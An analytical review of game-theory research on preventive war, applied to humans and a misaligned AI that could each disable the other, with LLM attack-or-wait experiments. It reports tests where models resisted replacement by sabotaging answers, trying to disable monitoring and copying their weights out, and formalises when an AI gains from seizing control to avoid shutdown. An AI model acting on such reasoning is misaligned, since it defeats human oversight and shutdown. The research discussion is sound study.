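When rockets were visible, peace depended on whether a strike would also disable the striker. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round, so neither ever had a lead, and neither struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player gained a lead. Thirteen of these pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the leader had the chance.

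The leading player could justify striking on financial grounds only by assuming that the race would continue. A player one rocket ahead in the second round might have to spend another AU$11 to stay ahead of a determined rival, whereas a strike cost AU$1.50. This reasoning depends on distrust, because a rival who cared only about money would have no use for rockets. Of those who bought rockets in the visible and hidden versions, 82% said they wanted protection from being deactivated, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to deactivate the other player.

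Players struck much less often when they could not see each other's rockets, but they did not spend less. They could not tell whether a strike would disable the other player, both players or only the striker, and this uncertainty protected the weaker player. In 16 pairs, one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and no one in those pairs struck. All three strikes in the hidden version disabled both players, and one of the strikers later admitted pressing the button by mistake.

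A permanent imbalance was more dangerous, particularly when it was small. Of the 21 strikes in the version with a half-rocket lead, 15 came when the players were half a rocket apart. The weaker player could overturn such a lead by buying one rocket while the stronger bought none. That purchase would not overturn a lead of one and a half rockets, and seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept at least this distance. A clearly stronger player could wait and see with less risk, much as Jervis argued about states that can withstand an attack.

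Trade cut the strike rate from 70% to 27%. In each round, players had a minute to agree how to divide AU$7. If they failed, each received only the lottery payoff, and a strike ended trade for good. This gave players a fairly small financial reason to keep the peace, since an equal split paid AU$3.50, at most AU$1.80 more than the lottery. The bargaining may also have built trust. Most players agreed on an equal split, and having more rockets made little difference to what a player demanded. Talks failed in only 4 of 228 attempts among peaceful pairs, compared with 3 of 17 among pairs that ended in a strike. Abbink and colleagues treat this comparison as only suggestive.

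### Fighting before a rival grows stronger

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) isolated the motive for preventive war by letting only the declining side fight, so it had no attack to fear. Two players divide 10 tokens in each of two stages. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts or fights. Fighting in either stage cancels any earlier deal and costs each player 5 tokens, and the winner takes all 20. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and 30% in the second.

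Fighting at once is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage, and any promise about the second stage is worthless, because by then fighting is worth only 1 token to the declining player, who would accept an offer of nothing if they already held 10. On this calculation, the declining player should always fight in the first stage.

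Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature of the game at a time. Students at Nanjing Audit University in China played each version for 20 rounds, usually with a new partner each time.

| Version of the game | Outcome if players only maximize expected payoff | Share of declining players who fought in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| Large power shift (80% to 30%) | war | 57% |
| Smaller power shift (70% to 30%) | peace | 41% |
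| Rising player's second-stage offer is binding | peace | 44% |
| Two minutes of free chat before each round | war | 29% |
| Same partner and roles in all 20 rounds | war | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | peace | 27% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | war | 72% |

The size of the power shift, the ability to commit and the cost of fighting all changed the rate of war in the direction the calculation implies, but by much less than a jump from certain war to certain peace. When a first-stage offer of 9 tokens would have prevented war, rising players offered that much only about half the time. Even when they offered all 10, a quarter of declining players fought, compared with 47% when the power shift was larger.

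Caution may explain some of the unexpected peace. With the large power shift, fighting gave an 80% chance of ending up with 15 tokens and a 20% chance of losing 5. Many people might prefer a certain 10 tokens to that gamble, even though the gamble averages 11. Ten is also half of the 20 tokens at stake, which may have made the offer seem fair. Fairness probably also mattered when fighting cost 9 tokens. An offer of 7 should have been enough to prevent a fight in that case, but declining players often fought if they were offered less than 10. Rising players learned to offer the full 10, and war almost disappeared in the later rounds.

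The power to make a binding promise helped only when the promise was generous enough. Rising players offered less than the necessary 11 tokens across the two stages in 42% of cases, and 60% of those offers led to war. Offers of at least 11 tokens led to war 32% of the time. Rising players earned no more with the power to commit than without it, while declining players earned more.

Talking and repeated play both reduced war, although neither makes promises binding and so neither should prevent war if players consider only their payoffs. In every version of the game, the rising player also announced a planned second-stage offer. When the plan was not binding, announcing it had no detectable effect, but two minutes of free chat cut the rate of war from 57% to 29%. Pairs who chatted often agreed that the declining player would get either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or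 5 in each. The second arrangement required the declining player's trust, because the rising player could keep everything in the second stage. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 66% of the time without chat and 31% of the time with it. Distrust could also last, since among players who kept the same partner, a war in earlier rounds made another more likely.

A few players also retaliated at a loss. In the original version, 11% of declining players who had kept the peace in the first stage fought in the second, almost always because the two offers together came to less than 10 tokens. Fighting in the second stage was worth only 1 token on average, and no rising player had offered less than 3 in total. A declining player who cared only about tokens would never fight at that point, so a rising player who counted on this would sometimes have been wrong.

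## Humans and a misaligned AI that can each disable the other

Players in the laboratory often attacked out of fear, although attacking earned them nothing. An AI company and a misaligned AI could each also attack for gain. The company would profit from replacing a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system cannot pursue any goal once the company has shut it down. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models this conflict as a game in which each side can permanently disable the other. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would attack under present law, and that letting AI systems make contracts and own property could make peace the better choice for both.

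### What counts as an attack

The law treats an AI system as the property of whoever made it. The owner may copy, retrain or delete it, and courts and police will enforce that right. Owners also have a motive to exercise that right, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth far less than a replacement with an 80% overlap, and the owner loses the computing time the first system spends on its own goals.

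In the model, a human attack is anything that keeps the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining or total control. An AI attack is anything that keeps humans from pursuing theirs, perhaps with cyberattacks, biological weapons or drones. Under the first definition, even what a company would call a routine software replacement can count as a first strike.

Each side has reason to aim for a strike that permanently disables the other, because a victim that survives can regroup and retaliate. An AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would face a much larger coalition of humans. Humans who disabled the AI only temporarily would risk retaliation when it recovered.

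Such a model fits only what Salib and Goldstein call *moderate-power* AI. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however much its goals conflict with theirs. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity, so it would have little to fear from humans and perhaps no use for them. Moderate-power systems span a wide range between the two. They are roughly as capable as humans and might win or lose a conflict with them. Salib and Goldstein classify existing systems as low-power because their owners can switch them off, but think moderate-power systems are fairly likely in the near future.

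Some AI models have resisted replacement in tests. Salib and Goldstein describe two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. In response, models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the mechanisms monitoring them, and copied what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside servers. These tests support the assumption that an AI may act to avoid replacement. They are much weaker evidence about what an AI would gain from a full-scale attack, because the models had no real chance of disabling the people who ran them.

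### The game under present law

A side that doesn't attack can *ignore* the other, which means pursuing its own goals without interfering. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The payoffs rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker gains because it can use resources that the other side would have consumed. Attacking also has downsides, including the weapons it requires, collateral damage and the risk of a counterattack. Attacking is better than having to defend. If both sides attack at once, they destroy more than if only one does.

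These payoffs are a thousand times those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, so attacking is again dominant for both sides. By Fearon's inequality, no division would satisfy both, because restraint produces 6,000 to share and each side could get 5,000 by attacking first. Threatening the AI with punishment would not deter it. It already expects humans to shut it down if they can, so a penalty adds nothing to what it stands to lose.

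Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce an assurance game or a game of chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these problems to solve. The choice matters because a moderate-power AI is by definition one that might lose. As in the earlier example of a strike that may not disable its victim, attacking a peaceful side is then worthwhile only if the strike is more likely to work than to fail. If either side's strike is that likely to work, conflict is unavoidable, because the other side will expect an attack and do better by attacking too. If neither strike is that likely to work, the game is an assurance game.

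### A right not to be deleted

The law might protect a misaligned AI from the worst outcomes by barring companies from deleting it or changing its goals without its consent, while still letting them make it work almost entirely for human ends. The humans' hostile move would then be to *exploit* the AI, and the AI's peaceful move would be to *obey*.

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
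| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Only the bottom-left cell has changed, because legal penalties for mistreating the AI move 1,500 from humans to the AI. If humans exploit the AI, it now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. If the AI obeys, humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives both sides more than mutual attack would.

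This peace depends on humans exploiting the AI. If they left it alone, it would get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by obeying. People who stopped exploiting AI systems out of sympathy would therefore put themselves in danger.

The arrangement also requires the attacker's prize to exceed 4,000, which is the sum of the 1,000 that the AI can get from mutual war and the 3,000 that humans can get by leaving it alone. Making attacks less profitable can therefore make the arrangement fail. With a prize of 3,999 instead of 5,000, for example, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and the law must still give an obedient AI more than 1,000, or it will attack. But humans then keep less than 2,999, so they would rather leave an obedient AI alone and get 3,000, and an AI that they leave alone will attack.

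Salib and Goldstein conclude that no version of this right would produce a safe equilibrium with a prize of 3,999. That is true if each side must settle on one move, but there are also *mixed* equilibria, in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the law gives the AI 1,001 and leaves humans 2,998, the AI attacks about once in 500 times in the mixed equilibrium. With a prize of 3,500, it attacks about a third of the time. The remedy therefore becomes less effective gradually as the prize shrinks, although even a 1-in-500 chance of attack is alarming when the attack could destroy humanity.

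A more serious problem is that the AI has to believe the right will last. Every unit the right gives the AI comes from humans, so a more generous right gives humans more reason to repeal it. An AI that expects repeal also expects an attack afterwards, so it has reason to attack first. Humans who think the AI will soon be stronger also have a preventive motive to attack.

### Many small trades

A contract in which humans and the AI promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because no court would survive to punish the side that broke it. But courts can enforce smaller deals, such as one in which an AI develops a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals.

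Without a court, each deal is a small prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The hostile move is to take the goods or money and give nothing in return. If the victim can sue, the cheat has to pay damages and legal costs, which leaves each of them with 2. Each side then does better by keeping the deal, whatever the other side does.

The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate what it earned, and the right to sue people who damaged it or its property. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights such as voting. They advise against rights to self-improvement, reproduction and comprehensive privacy, because an AI could use these to gain power quickly or in secret.

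In each round of the full game, the two sides can trade and get 3 each, or either can attack and end the game. Attacking a peaceful partner yields 5,000. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has 5,001, so peace that lasts that long is worth more than attacking at the start.

This result depends heavily on how the model counts payoffs. An attacker's total payoff is 5,000 no matter when it attacks, so an AI that has already earned 4,500 from trade would gain only 500 more by attacking. A real attacker would probably keep much of what it had earned. Its past earnings would then not affect its decision, and it would hold back only if it expected at least 1,667 further rounds.

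In the example in the article's appendix, peace depends on an attacker not keeping what it has already earned from trade. The game has three rounds, trade is worth 4 a round, and an attack on a peaceful partner is worth 10. Peace survives because three rounds of trade yield 12, which is more than the 10 from attacking. If an attacker in the last round could keep the 8 it had already earned, it would end up with 18, so it would attack. Expecting this, the players would also attack in earlier rounds.

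The calculation also leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more rounds, but that is true only if the parties are patient enough. With a discount factor of 0.999 a round, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough. The factor has to be at least 0.9994, which is less demanding if each round is one contract and the parties make thousands of contracts a year. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 a year would need trade worth at least 5% of the attacker's prize every year.

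The model also leaves out what a victorious AI would earn after the war. Like any attacker that keeps profiting after disabling its victim, the AI would have no reason to prefer peace if it could earn as much alone as it would with humans, however patient it was. The case for peace therefore depends on humans providing something valuable that the AI would lose by disabling them.

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could remain useful even to an AI that does every task better. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. Economists say the accountant has a *comparative advantage*. In the same way, an AI with too few specialized chips might pay people to maintain its servers instead of using the chips to control repair robots. But if the AI is short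 of energy, which people also need to survive, it may do better to seize the energy and let them die. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails in that case.

Human conflicts offer some indirect evidence that trade discourages violence. One study found less religious violence in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. In neither case could one side expect to eliminate the other and take everything it owned. The rocket game of Abbink and colleagues is a closer match because it involved disabling strikes, which trade made much rarer. But strikers in that game took nothing from their victims, so fear was the only motive for striking that trade had to outweigh.

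### Trust still matters

Trade turns the game into an assurance game once lasting trade is worth more than 5,000, but both sides attacking is still an equilibrium. The table applies critical risk to the payoffs above, assuming that if the other side attacks, it does so at once.

| Rounds of trade expected | Value of lasting trade | Attacking pays if the expected chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|
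| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 1,750 | 5,250 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 91% |

At 1,667 rounds, the slightest suspicion would lead to war. Trade has to be worth well over 5,000 for peace to hold when either side has much doubt about the other.

Salib and Goldstein think the law could also reduce that doubt. Humans who grant rights to an AI while they can still control it give up value they could have taken by force, which makes the grant more convincing than a promise. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights as soon as AI systems can benefit from using them, well before any system is dangerous.

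One objection is that humans might be unable to take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would probably unite against AI systems after a frightening attack, and that the rights would be unlikely to stop them. This is reassuring for humans, but it makes the rights less reassuring for an AI, since a peaceful system might reasonably fear losing them because of something another system did.

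### How much shutdown risk an AI would accept

The AI in this model attacks partly because it expects humans to shut it down. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how large that risk must be for the AI to gain more by seizing control. The AI earns a reward of 1 in each round that it operates. In each round, humans shut it down with probability *p*, after which it earns nothing. If the AI instead confronts them at the start, it loses the first round's reward and a one-time amount *C*, but then runs forever with no risk of shutdown.

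With a discount factor δ, cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)) and confrontation is worth δ/(1 − δ) − *C*. The AI gains by confronting humans if *C* is below this threshold:

*C\** = δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − *p*))

If δ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1% a round, a future without shutdown is worth 99 rounds of reward to the AI, and cooperation is worth about 50.25. The AI therefore confronts humans if doing so costs less than 48.75 rounds of reward. With the same δ, the formula also gives the highest shutdown risk the AI would accept at each cost.

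| Cost of confrontation, in rounds of reward | Confrontation pays if the shutdown risk per round is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.12% |
| 25 | 0.35% |
| 50 | 1.1% |
| 75 | 3.2% |
| 90 | 10% |

This AI is more dangerous if it is patient, because it then places more value on the future that shutdown would take away. An impatient version with a discount factor of 0.5 would not confront humans even if confrontation carried no penalty and the risk of shutdown were 50% each round.

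Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If they know that the AI would gain from confrontation, they shut it down, so peace is not an equilibrium. Peace can be an equilibrium only if the cost of confrontation is above the threshold, so that confrontation would leave the AI worse off. Even then, humans may shut the AI down first if they suspect that it will turn on them.

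The formula treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, although humans control it. At a cost of 10, raising that risk from 0.1% to 1% a round changes the AI's better option from cooperating to fighting. Humans who become more willing to shut the AI down could therefore create the threat they feared. Saklakov notes that expecting an imminent attack would increase the AI's incentive to fight, but does not include this in the formula.

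Two other assumptions favour confrontation. The first is that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant shutdown, the AI in the main example would need a 51% chance of success to prefer confrontation, even if the attempt itself caused it no losses. The second is that the AI gets as much reward without humans. If losing their help halved its reward, a risk-free future would be worth 49.5, slightly less than the 50.25 from cooperation, so cooperation would be better even if confrontation caused no losses. Trade could restrain this AI, but only if about half of its reward depended on humans.

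### Strength that nobody can measure

So far, both sides have known the payoffs. In practice, they might disagree about who would win. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining approach and argues that such disagreements are unusually likely between humans and AI.

For example, suppose war would destroy 20% of what the two sides are contesting. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each values war at 56% of the original total, so no division can satisfy both. With losses of 20%, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

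It is hard to estimate each side's odds of winning a war from tests of AI systems. A score on a multiple-choice exam, for instance, is little help in predicting who would win. Humans and AI have never fought a war, and a system may behave differently in a new situation than it did in testing. Humans may also be overconfident if they think of AI as a tool that could never resist them, and either side may bluff. Goldstein recommends better tests of military capabilities, war games that include AI systems, and more research on how these systems work internally.

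Better measurement helps when both sides overestimate their chances, but it would not necessarily bring peace. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both sides know the payoffs exactly and attack anyway. An accurate test could also reveal that the AI is about to overtake humans, which would give humans a reason to attack before that happens.

### More than two players and two moves

The model treats humanity as a single player, but the company that owns an AI normally decides whether to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein note that the company would get most of the benefit, while much of the risk would fall on other people. In an invented example, a shutdown saves the company $100 million but carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $10 billion. If the company bears only a thousandth of that, its expected loss is $10 million, and it goes ahead with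 the shutdown. Humanity as a whole would have chosen restraint, so a table that shows only humanity's total payoffs would wrongly predict that the company holds back.

Human groups may also compete for control of the AI. Saklakov suggests that one faction might offer it rewards for loyalty, which could make confrontation attractive to an AI that would otherwise remain peaceful. Rights granted by one country would offer the AI little protection from an attack by another.

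AI systems may be divided too. Salib and Goldstein think copies with identical goals could act as a single player if they can coordinate. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with many different designs to make it harder for them to act together. This could lower the odds of a successful AI attack, but it would also make peace harder to negotiate, because no single system could promise restraint on behalf of the others.

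Real disputes also allow moves between leaving the other side alone and trying to destroy it. For example, a company could restrict an AI's access to computers, and the AI could refuse to work. If both sides could trust that these smaller moves would not escalate, the two-move model would be too pessimistic.

Goldstein doubts that humans and a misaligned AI would keep a war between them limited. Human enemies have often limited their wars by respecting boundaries that both sides recognize, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. Schelling called these *focal points*. They work best when each side has something similar to protect. An AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may stand inside human cities, so neither side may have an obvious way to retaliate in kind without escalating. Goldstein's proposals include separating civilian from military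 AI systems, giving AI a territory of its own, perhaps in Antarctica, and publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing centre. The list would make clear in advance what an attacker would lose in retaliation, but it would also identify targets for each side.

### An AI that expects to grow stronger

Trade has to keep the peace for a long time, and an AI could become much more powerful in the meantime. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect this: AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may help build better ones. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because they leave little time to renegotiate. Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. For example, an AI would become weaker by accepting an off-switch or stronger by winning the right to improve itself.

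Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the usual problem of preventive war because both sides gain from it, but the payoffs in their model stay the same over time. If humans expect that the AI will be able to destroy them safely after 1,000 more rounds, they can count on a payoff of only 3,000 from trade, compared with 5,000 from a successful surprise attack now. An AI that understands this has reason to attack first, even though it would be stronger if it waited. If it thinks humans will not attack, it can trade peacefully until it is strong enough to win easily, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that the peace will last.

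Their main reply is that an AI that could win a war may still have reason not to start one. War could destroy resources it wants, and humans close to defeat might destroy more. Trade might also become more valuable as the AI improves, because the computing time it spends on minor tasks could go to increasingly valuable work. Only an extremely powerful AI could ignore both considerations. This is a good reason to think that a modest advantage would not lead an AI to attack, but it gives little reassurance about an AI whose abilities keep growing.

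They also argue that AI rights are unlikely to make matters worse overall. In their model, humans and a moderate-power AI without rights would fight almost at once, so at worst rights would only delay the war. They concede that delay could hurt humans if the AI used its earnings to become a high-power system, because humans might then lose a war they could have won earlier.

This argument depends heavily on war being the default. Under the paper's own payoffs, humans get 1,000 if the alternative to granting the AI rights is mutual war. If they grant rights, they get about 5,000 if peace lasts and, ignoring anything they earn in the meantime, nothing if the AI later destroys them. Granting rights is then worth the risk if peace has more than a 20% chance of lasting. If the two sides would have left each other alone anyway, humans would get 3,000 without granting rights, and the required chance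 rises to 60%.

To keep the AI from becoming too powerful, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to its rights. The law could forbid it to improve itself without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. The law could also require it to report how it uses its computing power and to share copies of its weights with regulators. An AI with property and contracts has something to lose, so fines and trading bans could deter it. Penalties would have to reflect how much a violation helped the AI escape control, because a violation might do no immediate harm. Goldstein also proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow.

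These duties bind the AI only while humans can enforce them, so Salib and Goldstein also want humans to strengthen their defences. Even an off-switch that works only some of the time would make an attack riskier for the AI. They suggest a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. This would deprive the AI of something it badly needs while letting most ordinary computing continue. Unlike a court, the system could still retaliate after a successful first strike. But an AI could try to disable it before attacking, or stockpile enough chips to withstand the loss, so humans would have to keep improving the system as the AI improved.

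## Language models that choose each round to attack or wait

The formal models above show when an AI agent would gain by striking first. To test whether existing systems strike first, Chupilkin gave a simple version of the choice to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each round of a game, copies of the same model independently chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma.

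In the baseline version, Chupilkin told two agents that the game would last an unknown number of rounds, but stopped every game after ten. Before each choice, an agent saw its own earlier moves and the reasons it had given for them, but not the other agent's reasons. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. One version added a third agent. In another, the two agents knew there would be exactly ten rounds, and in another they could send public messages, which the other agent could read from the next round onwards. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games.

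| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | Share of games with war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown end | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 65% |
| Three agents | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 81.3% |
| Known end after ten rounds | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Public messages | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 42.5% |
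| All versions | 96.3% | 85% | 75% | 32.5% | 72.2% |

Behavior varied at least as much between models as between versions of the game. In the baseline game, Sonnet never attacked and GPT-5 almost always did, but all four models went to war in every game with a known end.

Most wars also began in the first round. In the baseline game, 51 of the 52 did, and the other began in the second.

| Version | Wars | Wars that began in round one | One attacker | Two or more attackers |
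|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown end | 52 | 51 | 25 | 27 |
| Three agents | 65 | 59 | 14 | 51 |
| Known end after ten rounds | 80 | 60 | 28 | 52 |
| Public messages | 34 | 33 | 27 | 7 |

Two copies of GPT-5 seldom reached a second round, so they had little chance to learn about each other. The people in Abbink and de Haan's experiment played many rounds together, and trust reduced hostility among them.

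### The reasons the models gave

Chupilkin asked the models to explain each choice privately. GPT-5 wrote in one baseline game that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". This is correct, because an agent that attacks gets at least the third-best outcome, while one that waits may get the worst. Sonnet waited in round one to signal cooperation. In later rounds, it argued that an attack would give up a series of good outcomes for a single better one.

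These arguments conflict partly because the prompt doesn't state whether payoffs add up over the rounds. If every peaceful round adds to the payoff, Sonnet has a good reason to wait. But an agent could read the ranking as applying once, to how the game ends. Attacking in round one is then never worse than any other plan, because it yields the best outcome against an agent that would have waited and avoids the worst outcome against one that attacks. On this reading, GPT-5 was right, and even an endless game would give an agent no reason to wait.

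Chupilkin also sorted the explanations by recurring phrases. In the baseline game, 50.8% were about cooperating without knowing when the game would end, and 27.9% were about precaution or preemption. With three agents, the share about cooperation fell to 41.1% and the share about precaution or preemption rose to 34.4%. Peaceful agents count far more than attackers in these shares, because ten peaceful rounds between two agents produce 20 explanations, while a war in round one produces two. The 28 peaceful baseline games supplied about 84% of the baseline explanations, and Sonnet alone wrote about 60%.

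A model's explanation may also leave out what caused its choice. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) instructed copies of a small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, to deceive their partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The wording of the model's private reasoning did not show whether it was about to break a promise to cooperate. Its internal activations, the numbers that the network computes while producing an answer, separated the two cases perfectly. Only 25 of the 1,261 promises compared were ones the model meant to keep. Still, the result is a good reason to treat Chupilkin's logs as evidence of which arguments the models can produce, and to be more careful about treating those arguments as the causes of the attacks.

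### Does a known end make attack best from the start?

The models' main argument for attacking in the ten-round game was *backward induction*. They argued that peace would fail in the known last round, so it would also fail in the round before, and so on back to the first. Gemini spelled out the steps and concluded that it should attack in round one. GPT-5 gave a shorter version of the same argument.

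Backward induction is straightforward in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where play continues after an attack. The argument requires that a player's later payoffs not depend on its current move, as a proof in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) shows for a similar game about giving.

In Chupilkin's game, an attack in round nine cancels round ten, so the attacker gives up its round-ten payoff. Suppose payoffs add up over the rounds and, consistent with the ranking in the prompt, an agent gets 3 for a round of peace, 1 if both attack, 3.5 if it attacks while the other waits, and 0 if it is attacked while waiting. In round ten, both agents attack and each get 1. In round nine, an agent that expects the other to wait can get 3.5 by attacking. If it waits, it gets 3 in that round and 1 in round ten, a total of 4, so waiting is the best reply to waiting.

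Peace is also an equilibrium in every earlier round, and it is safer when more rounds remain. The table shows how likely an attack would have to be for striking to be the better choice, assuming both agents would otherwise keep the peace until round ten.

| Current round | Value of peace until round ten | Attacking pays if the expected chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 33% |
| 8 | 7 | 78% |
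| 5 | 16 | 93% |
| 1 | 28 | 96% |

With these payoffs, the models attacked in the round when they had the most to lose from war. Mutual attack in round one is still an equilibrium, as in any assurance game, but knowing when the game will end does not make it inevitable.

If an unanswered attack is worth 5 instead of 3.5, it beats waiting in round nine, which is worth 4, the sum of the payoffs for one round of peace and one of mutual attack. Attack is then dominant in round nine and, by the same comparison, in every earlier round. A ranking alone cannot show whether an unanswered attack is worth more than 4. But if the ranking applies only once, to the end of the game, backward induction leads to an attack in round one whatever the numbers are.

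Even when an unanswered attack is worth 5, attacking immediately is best only for an agent that expects its opponent to attack in round one or two. Against an opponent that will wait until round ten, it is best to keep the peace for eight rounds and attack in the ninth, which yields a total of 29, compared with 5 for attacking immediately. The case for attacking in round one therefore depends on the opponent also reasoning backward from the final round to the first or second.

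Other experiments suggest that language models often do not follow backward induction that far. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Play continued after a hostile move, and the prompt stated the number of rounds, so backward induction implies no cooperation at all. The table gives the share of cooperative choices by three of the models across Affonso's cooperation games.

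| Model | Round one | Round ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3% | below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in every round up to the ninth. People also tend to cooperate less as a known end approaches, and usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found similar differences over 20 rounds. Against a partner programmed to be generous, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 never did. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the prompt had described the partner as cooperative, and otherwise took more account of the partner's facial expressions.

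Knowing when a game will end therefore does not always lead language models to attack early. The chance to retaliate may explain some of the difference from Chupilkin's result, since an agent that trusts the wrong partner in an ordinary repeated game loses one round and can then retaliate. But the studies by Affonso and by de Melo and colleagues also used different models and prompts, and many of the opponents followed fixed rules, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of retaliation.

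Some models may react to the words "ten periods" without working through the game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. Smaller models behaved the same way in both cases. None of the models reasoned back from the last round. The larger models in Chupilkin's study could write out that reasoning, but they appear to have applied a textbook result without checking whether it fitted a game that ends once a player attacks.

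### A third agent

War became more common with three agents, and the models' explanations mentioned the danger of somebody attacking first more often. But adding an agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one attack is enough to start it.

GPT-5 Mini, for example, went to war in 75% of its baseline games, the rate expected if each of two copies attacked half the time. Three such copies would go to war in 87.5% of games. The same calculation for all four models gives an overall war rate of about 71%, compared with the baseline's 65% and the 81.3% that Chupilkin observed. The calculation assumes that copies of a model decide independently. This assumption fits the baseline results well, since it implies about 26 wars in which both copies attacked, and there were 27.

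About a third of the increase can therefore be explained without any change in behaviour. Most of the rest came from Sonnet, which went from no wars to six. The other three models also became more aggressive, but they were already so close to constant war that their war rates could hardly rise. At least 73% of their agents attacked in the three-agent version, compared with 66% in the baseline.

In Chupilkin's experiment, a third agent can only add to the danger. The game ends after the first attack, so the third agent cannot defend a victim or punish an attacker. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, a third party may strike anyone who attacks or protect anyone who doesn't, which weakens the case for striking first. Chupilkin's experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that restraint is harder when an agent has to trust more parties and none of them can help it.

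### Messages that arrived too late

Public messages appeared to reduce war from 65% of games to 42.5%. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling, reciprocity and the building of trust. The timing makes that explanation doubtful, because agents could read a message only in the round after it was sent. The whole drop in wars, from 52 to 34, came from round one, where wars fell from 51 to 33 before any agent had read a message.

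War was rare after round one. Of the games that reached round two, one of the 29 baseline games and one of the 47 games with messages ended in war. Later messages may have helped maintain the peace, but agents without messages maintained it almost as well.

Knowing that it will be able to talk could still make an agent more willing to wait, since it has more to gain from reaching round two. The prompt's wording might also have made cooperation seem more appropriate. Chupilkin could separate these explanations from the effect of the messages themselves by announcing a channel but delivering no messages, or by delivering the first messages before the first choice.

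In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small models played repeated games and received messages before each choice, including the first. Hostile moves did not end play. Messages raised the share of cooperative choices by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game, and made the models' choices much steadier. Without messages, two of the four models switched between cooperation and hostility in almost every round, even in a game where cooperation was always the better move. Some of the benefit therefore came from correcting erratic play rather than from reassuring a frightened opponent.

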